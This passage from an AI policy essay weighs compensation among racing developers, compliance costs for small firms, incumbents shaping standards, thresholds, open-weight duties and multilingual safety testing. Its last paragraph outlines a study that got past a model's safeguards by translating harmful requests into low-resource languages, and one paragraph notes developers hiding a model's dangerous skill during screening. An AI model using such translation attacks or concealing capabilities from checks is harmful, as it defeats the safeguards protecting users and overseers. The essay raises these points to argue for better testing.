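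States without nuclear weapons won compensation of this kind in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated only a ban on spreading the weapons. Other states objected to a permanent division between those that had them and those that didn't, so the superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* says the treaty and the institutions around it are part of the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons today. But it also cites evidence that states given civilian help were more likely to pursue the weapons. AI technology that a leader shares for harmless uses could likewise help a follower that later decides to race.

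Alternatively, the leader could let the follower use its model over the internet without revealing how it works. This would give the follower a better product to sell. It has the same weakness as cash, because the leader could cut off access once the follower had fallen too far behind to threaten a race.

A developer that is behind and short of chips may prefer computing power to other help. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that lets developers share computing power and data for a fee. The total fees would equal the cost of the extra catastrophe risk from faster progress, and a developer that bypassed the intermediary would lose access to later deals. But nobody knows how to price that risk reliably, and charging for it doesn't remove it. Extra computing power could also make matters worse in a market that already has too many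 firms.

Sharing profits makes losing the race less bad. In the earlier example of the pledge studied by Bova and colleagues, two firms promised to give away half of their profits, and the leader was ahead by 0.2, a fifth of the lead a firm gives up by being completely safe. If losing is as bad as a disaster, the pledge raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.20 to about 0.26 and the follower's from zero to about 0.10. The pledge takes effect only if every firm signs. The leader gains even though it gives money away, because the follower has less reason to cut corners, which lets the leader be more careful. With a lead above 0.8, though, the leader would refuse to sign, because it could already win fairly safely and keep all the profits.

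## Costs, rules and access for smaller developers and poorer countries

A leader has reason to compensate a follower only if the follower could otherwise race. Most AI companies and countries could not, so leaders don't need to compensate them to get their consent. They are still subject to the standards the leaders agree on, and have to defend themselves against the leaders' models.

### How the same bill weighs on different firms

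A company pays about the same for a lawyer to read a new law, or for an auditor to examine its procedures, whether it has ten customers or ten million. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. Suppose a small firm and a large one each face the full €400,000 bill and would each otherwise keep 15 per cent of revenue as profit.

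| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €4 million | €40 billion |
| Profit before the bill | €600,000 | €6 billion |
| Bill as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.001% |
| Bill as a share of profit | 67% | 0.007% |

If the large firm had to bring 50 systems into compliance instead of one, it would pay €20 million, or 0.05 per cent of its revenue. The small firm would still pay a share of its revenue 200 times as large.

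Many duties cost far less. California's economists estimated that a first-year risk assessment under the state's privacy rules takes 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, according to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*. That is $6,768 per firm, but the assessment covers ordinary business uses of data, not tests of frontier models.

For companies that train large models, compliance costs little compared with training. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put compliance at 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The Future Society, a nonprofit, was arguing for stricter rules and made the estimate before the Act was final. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, and a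 €400,000 compliance bill adds roughly 0.3 per cent. Chip costs are therefore much more likely than compliance costs to stop a newcomer to the frontier. The fixed cost of compliance matters most to firms that adapt other companies' models or build products on them.

The cost of testing depends heavily on how a standard requires the test to be run. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one research project spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, or about $490 per pairing. But a single run of the GAIA benchmark with a frontier model can cost $2,829. In another comparison, the cost of identical tasks could vary by a factor of 33 depending on the software around the model. A standard that requires an expensive set-up could therefore multiply a small developer's bill without improving the test.

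Delaying a release also hurts a small firm more than a large one. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body, under which developers would submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. For a start-up with one model and enough cash for a year, a 30-day wait would use up a twelfth of its remaining time, while a large company would continue selling its existing models. Hassabis would exempt start-ups, but a start-up that reached the frontier would presumably lose the exemption when it had most to gain from a quick release.

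### The argument that standards protect incumbents

Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, responded to Dario Amodei's September essay on pacing a day after it appeared. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few Silicon Valley companies writing them while also deciding how fast the technology advances. Step by step, the argument that he and other critics make runs as follows:

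- Complying with a standard costs a small firm more, relative to its revenue, than a large one.
- Companies that write a standard can choose tests and thresholds that suit them.
- Once the law or major customers require the standard, a firm that can't meet it loses its market.
- The leaders then face less competition, whether or not anyone is safer.

Helping to write safety rules can give a company an advantage even when compliance costs are low. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether a rival's model clears it. For example, a rule that every developer must have 40 security staff would cost a company of 5,000 people nothing extra, but it could ruin a company of 60, however well that company guards its models. Developers could also lose access to the US market, because Hassabis expects the tests run by his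 proposed body to start as voluntary and then become a condition of selling frontier models there.

Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 America's Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised three credit-rating firms but published no criteria for recognising others. Those three were still the only recognised firms 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were so complex and dangerous that carmakers needed to control who sold and serviced them.

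The ratings case is more complicated than Gomez suggests. The Commission admitted four more firms in the 1980s and 1990s, but mergers brought the number back to three. After Congress opened the status to any qualified applicant in 2006, several firms joined, but investors kept trusting the names they knew, and the same three firms still issue the great majority of ratings. A standards body for AI should therefore publish its criteria for accrediting auditors, but that may not be enough to create competition among them. The European Union eventually cut back carmakers' exemption and required them to share technical information with independent garages, which suggests a less drastic remedy than abolishing a standard.

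Andrew Ferguson of the FTC said, as his personal opinion, that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption from competition law want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026)). Together, the two could let the leading companies agree to slow down while regulation kept out newcomers who would have undercut them, though either could be harmless alone. A month earlier, Ferguson had said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, and that he worried more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). If he is right about the cost, the leading companies face more potential newcomers and have more reason to want barriers to entry.

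Defenders of open models see concentrated power as a danger in itself. Databricks co-founder Konwinski (2026) takes the risk of misuse seriously, but warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a handful of companies are starting to decide who may work at the frontier and what research those people may do. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai), argues that security comes from broad access.

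The critics also have commercial interests. Cohere sells models that customers run on their own machines, and it gains when buyers distrust its American rivals. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez, the company's CEO, wants governments and the public to find the solutions in consultation with industry. He therefore objects to who writes the standards, and a government could address most of that objection by writing them openly.

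Smaller developers sometimes accept rules that larger ones reject. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that when the EU issued its code of practice for general-purpose models, the French developer Mistral said it would follow the code and the far larger Meta refused. Mistral may have judged that a clear code would save it legal work.

### How well the replies hold up

Free tools such as AISI's Inspect reduce costs for small developers, though they still have to pay for computing power and staff. Open standards also reduce costs. A speaker at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* argued that smaller firms can rely on them instead of building their own risk management systems.

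Public testing shifts the cost of testing from developers to taxpayers, but only if the government has enough testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers said in July 2026 that they had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Staff at CAISI, the American testing centre, had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time after Mythos Preview appeared (Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*). If government testers have time for only a few models, they will probably start with the leading developers' models, and small developers that need a certificate would wait longest for a free test.

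Supporters of common standards also say that an accident at one company would hurt them all, so small firms benefit from a minimum standard as much as large ones. But AI customers, unlike those of the nuclear operators, can switch to a rival. When Anthropic had to take two models offline in June 2026, Cohere reported a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses that wanted to diversify, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. The comparison is imperfect because the cause was a government order, not an accident. Even if an accident did hurt the whole industry, that would justify having a standard but wouldn't show that the leading companies should write it.

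The strongest reply is that lawmakers can exempt small firms. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, provides evidence of how a broad law can affect small firms when it does little to spare them. It took effect in May 2018 and applied to almost every business that handled Europeans' personal data.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the apps and that the number of new apps then fell by half. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) estimated that profits fell by 8 per cent on average at companies exposed to the law. Profits fell by almost twice as much at small technology companies, but changed little at the largest ones.

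Customers' choices added to the effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside services over 27,000 websites used, such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, sites used 15 per cent fewer of these services for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated on a standard index. Most of the change disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

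These results support the claim about costs but don't test the claim about authorship, because the technology companies didn't write the GDPR. The law exempted firms with fewer than 250 employees from keeping certain records, but only if they handled personal data occasionally, and almost any firm with a payroll or a customer list handles it regularly. California's frontier law has a much clearer exemption, so the GDPR is a poor guide to that law's effects, but a better guide to the effects of the EU AI Act's rules for ordinary products such as recruitment software, which thousands of small firms sell.

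### Where to draw the line

American rules combine a high threshold for computing power with one for cost or revenue, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations but reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). In California, a company with lower revenue must still publish a transparency report before releasing a model trained above the computing threshold, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* notes. The argument in *SB 53 FAQs* that the bill put no new duties on small developers is therefore not quite accurate for the law as passed.

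A revenue threshold exempts firms that couldn't afford to comply, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing yet. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company can't get under the threshold by moving its research into a small subsidiary. A computing threshold tracks what a model can do more closely, but it covers more firms as chips get cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $139 million today will cost about $35 million in four years.

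The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models start at a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and apply regardless of a developer's revenue. Small firms mostly get help instead of an exemption. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision, along with dedicated advice channels and encouragement to help write standards. Developers can use free or cheap compliance checkers to find out which duties apply to them, though *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) stresses that small firms often lack the legal expertise to interpret those duties. The European Commission also proposed extending simplified paperwork to companies somewhat above the usual size limit for a small firm.

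The EU's fines can be much harder on a small developer of a general-purpose model than on a large one, because the maximum is never below €15 million. A developer with an annual turnover of €30 million could be fined up to half of that. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, but a cautious investor will still take the maximum into account.

### When the exempt model is the dangerous one

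A small firm can release a dangerous model by training a modest one for hacking, or by removing the safeguards from a large open one. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that thresholds based on computing costs could flag harmless systems and miss smaller models with real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. In the earlier example with three developers, if the law exempts C, the careless one, C's 20 per cent risk of causing a disaster remains however well A and B comply.

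Screening every model cheaply, and fully auditing only those that show a dangerous skill, avoids most of this dilemma. Suppose 100 small developers have one model each, and two of the models are dangerous. Suppose also that a screen costs $3,000 (a little more than that GAIA run) and a full audit costs $400,000.

| Rule | Total cost | Dangerous models audited |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small developers | $0 | None |
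| Audit every model | $40 million | 2 |
| Screen every model, audit those flagged | $1.1 million | 2, if the screen catches both |

If the screen also flagged five harmless models, the total would rise to $3.1 million, still less than a tenth of the cost of auditing everyone. A developer that must pay for its own audit has a reason to hide a model's dangerous skill during the screen, so a government or the large developers should probably pay. Large developers would have some reason to pay, because a disaster at a small firm would harm them too.

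### Votes, and duties that end at release

Small developers can influence a standard only if they take part in writing it. Hassabis proposes a board with a majority of independent experts, along with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. If the board had nine members and only one represented open-source developers, that member could raise an objection early but couldn't block a rule. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI may give open-model developers less influence at first. 李 reports that some in the industry worry these developers would struggle to help write its standards. The authority doesn't expect to assess most of them in its first round, so it could write rules without them and apply those rules to them later.

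Industry funding can also give companies influence over the body they fund. If each company paid in proportion to its revenue, small firms would owe little, but the body would depend on its two or three largest members unless they were legally required to pay. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposes giving governments and civil society a role in setting the standards.

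Open-weight developers face a different obstacle, because some duties depend on a developer controlling its model after release. If the European Commission orders a company to withdraw a closed model, the company can shut off access the same day. The developer of an open model can delete its own copy, but not the thousands that others have downloaded.

A rule can instead require equivalent care before release. The developer would test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and test what further training could add. It could give security partners access first, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, and companies that host the model for customers could watch for misuse. Under this rule, a developer might be able to release a closed model with a dangerous skill behind filters, but not an open model with the same skill. Open developers would lose business as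 a result, but the difference follows from how much control each developer keeps over its model. Regulators should also count what people lose when an open model is unavailable. Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself in July 2026, and countries without a frontier developer may depend on open models.

### Access that another government can end

In mid-June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company took both models offline for everyone (Observer, *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst*, 2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June. According to Hyperdimensional, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then appeared to go only to a small set of American companies, at the government's request. Defenders elsewhere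 lost access through no fault of their own and had no way to restore it.

Early-access programmes such as Project Glasswing also help people outside them. A bank in Ghana that runs Windows and Firefox is protected by the same patches as a bank in New York, provided that it installs them. But the programmes' partners are unlikely to look for flaws in the bank's locally written payment software or in a ministry's tax system. To find those flaws, someone in the country needs a capable model or a security company that has one. If the country has to wait for a similarly capable open model, criminals will get that model at the same time.

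In July 2026, Sam Altman proposed an American-led forum that would set safety standards and make the technology available to nations and companies that take part and follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would offer access in exchange for restraint. But a poor country has little restraint to offer because it isn't building a frontier model, and it would have no good way to respond if the United States later withdrew access. A written commitment to keep security tools available during disputes would help it more than a seat at the forum.

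Even a country with no AI industry has some power as a buyer. Governments can refuse to buy systems that haven't passed safety tests, as the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* suggests. Public procurement makes up about 13 per cent of output in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. A small state's contract may not be enough to change what a developer does, but neighbouring states could buy together and demand one set of tests.

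### Who runs the tests, and in which languages

Governments formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Kenya was the only African country among its ten founding members. The network has since published results from joint testing. In one exercise, led by Singapore, members including Kenya tested two open-weight models with over 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. Kiswahili was the only language of sub-Saharan Africa among the ten. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the AI models used to judge responses varied in reliability, so people had to check their ratings. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but testing a closed model before its release requires access from its developer.

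Several other initiatives are still mainly plans or work on different problems. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments declared support for a $60 billion AI fund, but that was a target, not committed money. The Commonwealth's AI consortium concentrates on skills, policy and data for small states rather than testing frontier models. African researchers have produced more concrete results on language. IrokoBench, published in 2024, tested models in 17 African languages and found that they did much worse than in English. But it measures reasoning and knowledge, so it can't show whether a model will refuse to help with a crime.

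Small teams can fill some of that gap. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs*, an account by one such team, argues that a few well-resourced organisations build most of the well-known benchmarks and leave some areas poorly covered. The team found that running a test twice removed most of the random variation and that a third run added little. For a test that costs $2,829 a run, doing two runs instead of three saves $2,829.

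Poor coverage of a language also endangers people who don't speak it. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used a free translation service to put harmful English requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back. By trying several languages, they got past the model's safeguards for 79 per cent of the requests, compared with about 1 per cent in English. Developers have trained several generations of models since then, so the figure is out of date, but an attacker in any country can still look for the language where a model's safeguards are weakest. A developer that pays Kenyan or Nigerian researchers to test its model in their languages therefore also protects its English-speaking customers.
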